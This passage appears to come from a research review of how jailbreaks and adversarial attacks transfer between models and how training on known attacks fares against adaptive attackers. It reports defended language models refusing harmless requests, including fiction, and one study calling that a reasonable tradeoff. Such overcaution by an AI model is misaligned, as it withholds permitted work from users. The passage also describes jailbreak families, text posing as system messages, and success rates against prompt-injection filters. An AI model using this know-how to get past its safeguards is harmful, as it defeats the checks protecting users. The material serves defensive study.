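This is a problem for a defender who learns from examples, because an altered digit in a report is one point in a region with many dimensions, and blocking it leaves the rest of the region open. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses the same geometry to argue that it may be infeasible to test a system against every attack that might transfer to it.

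Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the boundaries of different classifiers lie. Moving away from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was only 0.32. Their attacks took steps of length 5, which went past both boundaries. When they trained the second network on attacks, the gap grew to 0.63. That brought the total distance to 2.27, less than half the length of the step, so attacks on the undefended first network still worked on the defended second one.

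Models can differ in other ways and still have boundaries that are close together. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2016) found that the boundaries of different large classifiers lined up well, even though the directions in which their errors grew fastest were almost at right angles to each other.

If nearby boundaries explain transfer, attacks should transfer between very different kinds of classifier, and pushing an input further past the source model's boundary should help. The first prediction has support, since for most pairs among a neural network and two simpler kinds of classifier, the boundaries lay closer to each other than to the digit images. The second has less support. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, larger changes fooled the source model more often but did not transfer better, though those attacks had to produce one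 particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a case where transfer fails. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they added a marker to the two centre pixels of every image. The product of the two pixel values revealed the digit, but a linear classifier cannot multiply pixels, so only the quadratic one could use the marker. Small changes still fooled each classifier, but changes that fooled one did not fool the other. Two models can be equally fragile without sharing a weakness if they rely on different clues.

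### Fragile features that every model learns

Real models seem to rely on many of the same clues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this comes from the data. A feature here is any number $f(x)$ that a classifier could compute from an image $x$. Suppose the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change $\delta$:

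$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps it classify pictures, including fragile ones that people cannot see. An attacker can reverse these fragile features without visibly changing the picture.

They tested this by altering each training photograph imperceptibly so that a standard classifier gave it a particular wrong label, then using that label for training. Under a fixed rule, for example, every dog might be labelled a cat while still looking like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On a set of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would score 10%, it got 43.7% right. A classifier trained on the original photographs got 95.3%.

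The visible content of the altered photographs pointed to the wrong answers, so the new classifier must have learned from the imperceptible changes. Those changes therefore contained real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs, and were not just noise that happened to cause errors in one network.

The theory predicts that an attack will transfer to any model that has learned the same fragile features, whatever its design. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs of network on the mislabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original classifier. This is a correlation across five designs, so it is much weaker evidence than the training experiment. Ilyas and colleagues also cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that training on them did not produce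 a good classifier. This fits the theory, but it also means some adversarial examples have another cause.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two are not sharply distinct. On either account, the shared weakness comes from what the models learned in order to perform their task. A developer cannot simply remove it, and removing it may reduce accuracy.

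### Measuring how alike two language models are

A language model turns every prompt into long lists of numbers, one per layer, called representations. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer between models that represent prompts in similar ways.

The study used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gives 10,329 attacks, and sampled ten answers to each attack from every model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to someone with harmful intentions. An attack's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the attack counts as a success if the highest is at least 0.5. Sampling several answers mattered because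 the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one attack in five.

To compare two models, they fed both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and took each model's representation of each prompt from a layer about 80% of the way through. For every prompt they found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. Drawing an arrow from each prompt to each of its neighbours gives a graph $G$ for one model and $G'$ for the other. The similarity of the models is the number of arrows the two graphs have in common, divided by the number that appear in either:

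$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

The following example can be worked by hand. It has four prompts with one neighbour each, and each prompt's representation is a single invented number instead of thousands.

| Prompt | Number in model A | Nearest in A | Number in model B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | 0 | cake | 0 | cake |
| Bake a birthday cake | 1 | bread | 3 | poem |
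| Write a birthday poem | 5 | letter | 5 | cake |
| Write a thank-you letter | 6 | poem | 9 | poem |

Model A groups the prompts by task, while model B puts the two birthday prompts together. Each graph has four arrows. Two of them, bread to cake and letter to poem, appear in both graphs, so there are $4+4-2=6$ different arrows and the similarity is $2/6$, or about 0.33. Multiplying all of model B's numbers by ten would not change the similarity, because only the order of the distances matters. For the same reason, we can compare models whose representations have different lengths.

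The similarity score is lower than the share of neighbours on which two models agree. Models that agree on a share $s$ of their neighbours have $m=s/(2-s)$, so a similarity of 0.5 means that they agree on two thirds. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 among their models.

### What predicts transfer

The first predictor of transfer is how strong an attack is on the source model. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well an attack's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their score is the probability that an attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

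The second predictor is how similar the two models are. An attack's strength on the source model better predicted its success on the target when the models were more alike. No highly similar pair had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs had high scores. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

The team averaged the two directions for each pair of the 20 models, which gives 190 comparisons. The score rose with similarity much more regularly among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six models are that large, which gives 15 comparisons, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

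In a February talk on the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. A listener pointed out that the same model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very different things. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist. He had deliberately measured similarity on harmless prompts, a weaker kind of similarity, so that any correlation would be more impressive.

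### Making two models more alike

The team then tried to change how similar two models were, to see whether transfer would change too. They used distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The target model was the teacher, and its answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions made up most of the training data. The rest were the student's own refusals of harmful requests, which kept it from losing its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

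Distilling a model into one from a different family quickly made the two more similar in all three pairs tested. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours on which they agreed rose from about 44% to 59%. Distilling a model into a smaller one of the same family had almost no effect, presumably because the two were already alike.

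Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of 10,329 attacks and for new suffixes optimised against the students. The increase was marginal for the smallest student and much larger for the bigger ones.

Distillation changed only the student, so each attack in the fixed set worked as well on the teacher as it had before. But distillation changed which attacks were strong on the student. The strong attacks were now more often ones that also worked on the teacher, so the student's weaknesses had become a better guide to the teacher's.

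This is causal evidence that imitating a model's harmless answers makes attacks transfer to it. It is weaker evidence that similarity is the reason, because distillation changes much more than the one layer where the team measured similarity. Transfer also didn't follow the similarity curves closely during training. The team tested only three pairs, each with one training set-up.

Resistance may pass from teacher to student in the same way. Angell described a well-known persona jailbreak that worked well on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average score of almost 0.9, but badly on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to it. Angell chose this jailbreak because the gap between the models was unusually large, and he warned against drawing big conclusions from it. If the effect is general, a company that trains on a rival's ordinary answers could acquire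 some of the rival's defences along with some of its weaknesses, without either company sharing an attack.

### Why personas travel further than ciphers

A persona jailbreak asks a model to play a character or appeals to it in ordinary language, for example by claiming an expert's authority. A cipher jailbreak disguises a request by scrambling or encoding its text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., final version, ICLR 2026) reports that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher jailbreaks.

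The proposed reason is that a persona depends on the meaning of ordinary sentences, which all these models learned from large amounts of similar text, while a cipher depends on how well a particular model reads an odd format. A target that reads the cipher too badly may not refuse, but it won't give a useful answer either. In an example from Angell, a model misunderstood a disguised request and replied with harmless general information.

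This fits the ranking in *SoK*, where attacks on the quirks of particular models did worst. But the researchers describe their comparison of personas and ciphers as qualitative, and they did not test the explanation separately. A cipher should also work on more models as more of them learn to read it, so poor transfer among small models may not last.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the inside

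Optimised images almost never transferred between models in the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, which is surprising if shared representations let jailbreaks transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proposes that transfer depends on where an attack acts. An attack on the input changes the words or pixels that every model receives, whereas an attack on the representation changes the numbers inside one model, and another model may arrange its numbers differently.

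Suppose networks A and B compute the same two numbers and base their answers on the first number. A stores the numbers in order, B stores them in reverse order, and each reads the correct slot. The networks give the same answer to every input, so any change to the input affects their answers equally. But an attacker who tampers with the first slot will change only A's answer.

The researchers prove a general version. A network computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation and $w$ reads out the answer. A second network computes the same function with its representation rotated at random. Let $R$ be the harm that the best attack on the first network's representation does to the second, as a fraction of the harm it does to the first. On average $R$ is zero, because the attack is as likely to help as to hurt. If the representation has $H$ numbers, the typical size of $R$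 is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H=4096$, the length in Llama 3 8B, this is about 0.012, so the second network would feel roughly 1% of the effect.

The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and attacks on the representation mostly failed to transfer even between these. They then attacked language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that enter the model in place of words. A soft prompt optimised against one model rarely worked on another, but soft prompts transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama model that had gone through different amounts and kinds of further training.

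An optimised image has features of both kinds of attack. It is an input, but in the vision-language models studied, an adapter translates the image into the language model's internal numbers, and each adapter learns its own translation. The image's effect on the language model therefore resembles tampering with the representation. The measurements support this, since just after the adapter no two models represented the same pictures similarly. Text suffixes optimised against two of the vision-language models transferred far better than the images had, though unevenly, with success on 14 other models ranging from 0% to 100%.

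The account doesn't cover the transferable image jailbreaks that Cui and colleagues later reported, or models that process images and text in a single network from the start.

One study finds that shared representations make jailbreaks transfer, and the other finds that attacks on representations do not transfer. These findings are compatible because "shared" has a different meaning in each. Angell and colleagues' measure ignores rotation, because rotating a set of points doesn't change which ones are neighbours. An attack on the representation works only if the individual numbers line up. The soft-prompt experiments support this explanation. A direct comparison of the numbers gave scores below 0.05 for independently developed models and above 0.9 for the 13 related versions, out of a maximum of 1. On a measure of overall structure, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. Two models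 can therefore organise prompts in much the same way, which lets attacks in words transfer between them, while attacks on their internals do not.

### What a working suffix does to refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for features of models' internal representations that predict which suffixes transfer. They built on Andy Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction in a model's representation largely controls whether it refuses. This direction, $v$, is the average representation of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. Adding $v$ makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

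Three properties went with success:

- **The request:** how strongly the harmful request points along $v$ before anyone adds a suffix. Requests that point along it weakly are easier to get through.
- **The push:** how far the suffix moves the representation back along $v$, away from refusal.
- **The sideways shift:** how far the suffix moves the representation at right angles to $v$.

The team generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, the oldest from 2023, and tried them on 100 harmful requests. The push mattered most in three of the models, and the request itself mattered most in Vicuna. With the other properties held at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger went with odds of success about 21 times higher on Qwen 2.5 3B and about 3 times higher on Llama 3.2 1B. The sideways shift is the least reliable of the three properties, because its effect changed sign between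 models once the analysis included the other two. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the one it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation.

Most of this evidence concerns suffixes that work across requests on the same model, which is closer to universality than to transfer. The evidence on transfer between models comes from only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The same pattern appeared when suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few worked from Qwen to Llama 3.2 for the analysis to detect any pattern.

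The regressions are correlational, but the team also tested the effect of favouring suffixes with a larger push during the search. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting but fell below 1.4% at the strongest ones. So the push seems to be a cause, though a modest one in that test. Suffixes of this kind are also much less effective against newer commercial models, and the three properties may explain little about personas. Angell doubts that one mechanism explains every family of jailbreak, but there is some evidence for a common element. The forum post *jailbreak steering generalization* describes experiments on several open models in which adjusting a model's representations to counter one family of jailbreak also helped against others.

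An attack's push may explain why transfer is lopsided. Similarity between models cannot, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. Suppose 100 attacks have pushes of 1 to 100, and a weak model breaks above 50 while a robust one breaks above 95. All five attacks that break the robust model also break the weak one, but only five of the 50 that break the weak model (10%) also break the robust one. The real transfer matrix is less tidy, partly because answers vary from run to run and probably also because attacks differ in kind as well as strength.

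### From open models to commercial systems

All the language models in these experiments were open, because nobody outside a company can examine the representations of its closed models. The largest teacher in the distillation experiment had 27 billion parameters. The results of the contests between people and agents, which included closed models, loosely fit the explanation, since models from the same developer tended to fail in similar ways. But the contests didn't measure how similar the models' representations were, so they can't confirm it.

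Commercial systems also have classifiers, and two systems with similar main models may have different classifiers. Suppose an attack developed on another system has a 50% chance of getting past the target's main model and, independently, a 10% chance of getting past its classifier. It would then succeed 5% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the classifier can matter more than the similarity between the models.

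Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because a student model can learn to mimic another model from its harmless answers alone. They argue that strengthening the safeguards inside the model being copied cannot prevent this. A company can test and replace a classifier separately from the model. The researchers did not test this recommendation, and classifiers can share blind spots too.

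### Are models growing more alike?

The similarity measure comes from a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed that models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same way of representing the world. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If they are right, attacks should transfer more easily as models improve. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* adds that most modern models are trained on roughly the same internet data, and that with enough convergence even attacks on internal representations might start to transfer.

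Neither study of transfer tested whether models are becoming more similar over time. Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicted transfer more reliably among larger models, but this doesn't show that larger models are more similar. They compared 20 models at one point in time, and testing for a trend would require repeating the measurement on successive generations.

Models are more reliably similar when they descend from the same model. Many developers fine-tune an open model, which means they train it further for their own purpose. *One Leak Away* (2025) shows that the parent model's representations of jailbreaks are enough to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which ones will transfer to a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2 that wasn't used to build the predictor. Training on answers from another company's model may have a similar effect, judging by the distillation experiment.

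Models won't necessarily become easier to break as they grow more alike, since newer models have also held up better against the stored contest attacks. If models become both more robust and more alike, fewer attacks will work, but each one that does will probably work on more systems.

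## Does training on other models' attacks give general robustness?

Because models share weaknesses, a developer can train its own model on attacks that broke another developer's. This works well against attacks similar to those in the training data, and sometimes against unfamiliar ones. In published tests it has not stopped attackers who keep revising their attempts, and it often makes a model refuse harmless requests.

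### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network to make few mistakes on typical inputs. Adversarial training adjusts it to make few mistakes on the worst inputs an attacker could choose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

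Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution the images come from. The network's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is, and $\mathbb E$ averages over images. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

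In the formula's inner problem, an attacker looks for the allowed change to each image that maximizes the loss. In the outer problem, the developer trains the network by looking for the parameters that minimize the average of these worst losses.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal S$ fools the network, however the attacker searches for one. But the guarantee covers only $\mathcal S$, so a network that resists every small change to the pixels may still fail on a rotated image.

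Nobody can check every allowed change to an image, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst one with an attack that takes many small steps, each of which increases the loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and it ended at nearly the same loss every time. They took this as evidence that other attacks using the same kind of information would not do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of small colour photographs. Against transferred attacks, the figures were above 95% and 64%.

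Training on a collection of known attacks looks similar, but it solves a different problem. If $A$ is a fixed collection of changes taken from $\mathcal S$, then for any network and any image

$$\max_{\delta\in A} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The developer makes the left side small, but this puts no limit on the right side. Any wider protection depends on the network generalising from $A$ to the rest of $\mathcal S$. For a chatbot, $\mathcal S$ is vastly larger than $A$, because it contains any text that somebody could type.

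### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, ran the most direct test of learning from other models' attacks, using classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training against many-step attacks took a great deal of computation at that scale, so other researchers had used a single-step attack that needed less.

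A network that trains on one-step attacks against itself can lower its training loss by becoming robust, or by making the loss so jagged around each image that a single step leads the attacker in the wrong direction. In the second case, the training attacks get weaker and training appears to go well, although strong attacks still exist.

Tramèr and colleagues found that this had happened in a copy of a network called Inception v3 that had trained on one-step attacks. The one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a stronger attack achieved on that copy, compared with about 19% on an ordinary copy. When they started the attack with a small random change to move it away from the jagged region, the trained copy's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

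An attacker who builds the attack on a different network avoids the jagged region. Tramèr and colleagues used this for defence by taking some of their training attacks from other networks that had finished training. The network being trained could not weaken those attacks by reshaping its own loss, so it could lower its loss on them only by classifying the altered photographs correctly.

They then tested the trained network with attacks built on networks not used in the training. The table gives error rates for the Inception ResNet v2 design. The last column shows the highest error rate among 20 transferred attacks.

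| Training | Unaltered photographs | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Attacks on itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Attacks on itself and on outside networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

In the middle row, an attacker with no access to the network does more damage than one with full access, which suggests that some of the apparent robustness is illusory. Training on other models' attacks cut the worst error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, but raised the error on unaltered photographs by 0.4 percentage points.

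Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from using attacks that the network in training could not influence. Adding variety helped less. When Inception v3 trained on attacks from three outside networks instead of two, its worst error rate on transferred attacks fell only from 34.0% to 33.4%. The third network also took up training time that would have gone to attacks generated on Inception v3 itself, and error under a one-step attack of that kind rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. A company that collects attacks from more and more sources may see similarly small returns from each new one.

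A network trained with this method came first of 70 entries in the first round of a public competition in 2017, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under other teams' attacks. The eventual winner, which used a different technique, had the same average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

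### What stronger attacks did to the gains

Tramèr and colleagues proved that a network that resists the attackers it was trained against will also have limited error against a new attacker that transfers attacks, provided the new attacker is not much stronger on average. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) built a much stronger attacker in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*.

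"Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks" tested attacks on eight defences, including three networks that had trained on attacks made against other models. It built every attack using only four undefended networks. The standard one-step attack fooled the three defended networks 13% to 28% of the time. The paper's best attack fooled them 78% to 85% of the time on the same 1,000 photographs, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

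The defended Inception ResNet v2 had trained partly on attacks against an ordinary network of the same design. One-step attacks built on that design fooled it 10.2% of the time, but the new attacks, built on that design alone, fooled it 59.5%. So the network had learned to resist one method of attack but still had most of the weakness it shared with the ordinary network.

Dong and colleagues found that the defended networks relied on different parts of a picture than ordinary networks did, so an attack tuned closely to the parts an ordinary network relied on tended to fail against them. When the researchers made their attack less dependent on exact position, much of the protection disappeared.

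Training on borrowed attacks also gave little protection against an attacker with full access to the network. Under many-step attacks, networks trained this way had error rates similar to those of networks trained only on their own attacks.

### Language models trained on known attacks

*SoK* lists fine-tuning among the most common defences for language models. Fine-tuning builds resistance into the model and adds little computation when people use it. However, developers can share attacks but not the resulting resistance, because each model needs its own training.

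In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested how durable that resistance is. Of the 12 defences they put through adaptive attacks, three train the model on attacks that the developers generated in advance:

- Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues built an attacker model that proposed prompts, saw the responses and improved by trial and error. It succeeded on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.
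- StruQ is a defence against prompt injection. In its developers' test, an attacker tries to make the model produce a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The same attacker model succeeded in every case.
- MetaSecAlign is also a defence against prompt injection, and its developers reported a success rate of 2% for static attacks on agents. An automated search that kept revising its attacks raised the rate to 96%.

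A fourth defence, RPO, tunes a protective prompt against earlier attacks without changing the model. Adaptive attacks succeed against it 96% to 98% of the time.

Most of the attacker model's attempts on the trained models used text that posed as a message from the system itself. The training data had evidently not covered this kind of attack well enough. Nasr and colleagues compare the result with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed. They argue that adversarial training has given real robustness only when it searches for new attacks during training, as in the min-max formula, and only against the kinds of attack it searches through.

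### Filters and people

Filters trained on known attacks had similar trouble. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers that screen what an agent reads for prompt injections. At least three were trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks (Google keeps the details of the fourth, Model Armor, private). When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated search got past PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and past each of the other three in at least 90%.

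PIGuard's extra resistance came with much worse performance on ordinary tasks. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74% on these tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard. With PromptGuard it scored 72%, but attacks got past that filter in 94% of scenarios. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages, so a filter could catch them only by blocking many harmless messages too.

The test favored the attacker because the search had access to each filter's confidence that a message was an attack. An outsider attacking a commercial product often lacks this information.

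Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people attacked defended and undefended agents. Participants beat all 40 challenges. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search ran once on each. But the best single participant also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

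The contest is less informative about how much each defence helped. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard added. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. Participants varied widely in skill and persistence, and each figure comes from one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

### Leaving families of attack out of training

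When researchers test a defence on held-out attacks, how they choose those attacks matters a great deal. If a developer holds back a random tenth of its attacks, the held-out attacks will closely resemble the ones used in training.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a stricter test that leaves one whole dataset out of training at a time. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can do well on a shuffled test just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, reports that other researchers have found that shuffled tests inflate a standard measure of detector quality by several points.

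Training against one family of attacks can fail to protect against another, even when both are fairly simple. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score text, such as those that rank search results. An attack on such a model can succeed by making an irrelevant passage outrank a relevant one, so measuring success doesn't require judging whether an answer is harmful. Training against small word edits did not protect well against attacks that insert whole sentences. Combining several kinds of adversarial training worked better than any single kind, sometimes even against the attack that the single kind was meant for. It also improved the models' ordinary performance, which is unusual in this field.

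The best controlled comparison for a language model that answers requests comes from Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on jailbreaks that an attacker model had found by trial and error, without examples of existing attacks. They then tested the defended model on five families of attack that it had not trained on.

Their score is 0 if the model refuses, and otherwise rises towards 1 as the harmful answer becomes more specific and convincing. The table shows the average results for two sets of 100 harmful requests.

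| Attack family left out of training | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request after each failure (PAIR) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Another model explores many branching rewrites (TAP) | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Automated mutation of prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 |

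The average fell by 43.2%, from 0.48 to 0.27. Markasserithodi and colleagues then repeated the training with attacks from PAIR instead of those their attacker model had found, keeping everything else the same. This time the average fell by only 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five families in the test. The PAIR-trained model did well against PAIR but much worse against the other four. So training on attacks that come mostly from one family gives narrower protection.

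Even the broader training left the model weak against PAIR, which adapts its attacks when the model refuses. On one of the two sets of requests, the model refused 11% of PAIR's attempts both before and after training, though its answers became less useful to an attacker. Yet when Markasserithodi and colleagues tried a standard set of stored PAIR attacks on the same defended model, none succeeded. A different judge scored the stored attacks, so the two results are not exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for the change of judge to explain all of it.

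A narrower task can give far better results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the instructions its developer gives it. The researchers tested the detector on each of four families of attack after training it on the other three. On average it caught 99.98% of the attacks in the unseen family, and it raised no false alarms. An unfamiliar family was probably easier to recognise because all four pursue the same goal, whereas jailbreaks as a whole have much less in common.

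### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything passes every held-out test, so its resistance means little without a measure of how often it refuses harmless requests.

For example, in *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that strengthens or weakens some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. They left the model itself unchanged and compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 120 prompts, half of them harmful. The training attacks came from three families, and the test used 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine families, including those three. The table gives results for two of the four models they tested.

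| Model and defence | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 87.5% | 99.4% | 7.6% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1, AttentionSwitch | 99.4% | 97.8% | 14.0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuning | 97.1% | 10.4% | 93.6% | 24% |
| OpenChat 3.5, none | 43.2% | 99.4% | 4.0% | 64% |
| OpenChat 3.5, AttentionSwitch | 97.4% | 97.0% | 7.6% | 65% |
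| OpenChat 3.5, fine-tuning | 99.6% | 10.8% | 96.4% | 24% |

Fine-tuning did very well against attacks but ruined both models, which refused almost everything. A score of 24% on the knowledge test is no better than guessing, because each question has four options. A more careful fine-tuning recipe would surely do less damage, and 120 prompts is very little training data. AttentionSwitch kept nearly all of the protection with a modest rise in wrong refusals, which roughly doubled on these two models. However, the rejection rates combine familiar and unfamiliar attack families, and all nine families are general methods that nobody had adapted to beat this defence.

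The model that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe questions from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of the requests for definitions, but only 8% of the safe requests set in games or stories. Its average score on a test of conversation quality also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

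Many jailbreaks use fiction and role play, so the model seems to have learned to treat fiction as a warning sign. Markasserithodi and colleagues present this as a reasonable tradeoff because refusing such requests blocks a large share of real attacks, but it would make the model nearly useless to a novelist. Treating fiction as a warning sign may also explain why protection carried over so well to some attack families but not to translation, which involves no story. The model may have learned less about harmful intent than the average improvement implies.

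The method in *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains a model on abstract character traits, without any harmful material. It cut the success rate of TAP, one of the attacks in the CHASE test, from 26% to 6%. But the model then refused 97.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal representations, did slightly worse, at 99.6%. The researchers call the difference better calibration, which is generous given that both rates are close to 100%.

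The models in these experiments are small or old, and commercial developers train on far more data. The results still show that researchers cannot credit a fall in attack success to better judgement until they check what else the model now refuses.

### Whether an attack is possible and what it costs

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, to test whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. They say that a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in a day should not count as truly secure. This is the usual standard in computer security. A successful attack shows that a defence is insecure, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was not good enough.

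Most people who misuse AI don't have much skill or patience, so a defence that anyone can eventually beat may still prevent a lot of harm. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this point, calling filters limited but useful because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

Their data also show how much effort the attacks took. The table covers agents built on Llama 3.3 70B and on MetaSecAlign, the same model after training against prompt injection. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful task in the scenario. The adaptive search could use up to 800 queries.

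| Agent | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries before success | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B with PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38% |

Training on attacks stopped almost all static attacks and raised the agent's score on ordinary tasks. The static result is also a small example of protection carrying over, since MetaSecAlign's developers had trained it on plain text rather than on agents that use tools. But the adaptive search still broke nearly every scenario and needed only 23 more queries at the median. Adding the filter raised the count to 93 and roughly halved the score on ordinary tasks. The medians exclude scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the extra effort where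 the defence held.

Robustness also depends on the original model. The search needed a median of 58 queries against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, more than against MetaSecAlign, and it failed in a quarter of scenarios.

The experiments therefore address different claims. The success rates of Nasr and colleagues show that attacks on these defences are possible. Their query counts and the held-out tests are evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Each held-out attack stops after a limited effort, so a low score means only that this effort was not enough. The attack by Dong and colleagues is evidence about both possibility and effort, because it beat the defended networks without sending them a single query.

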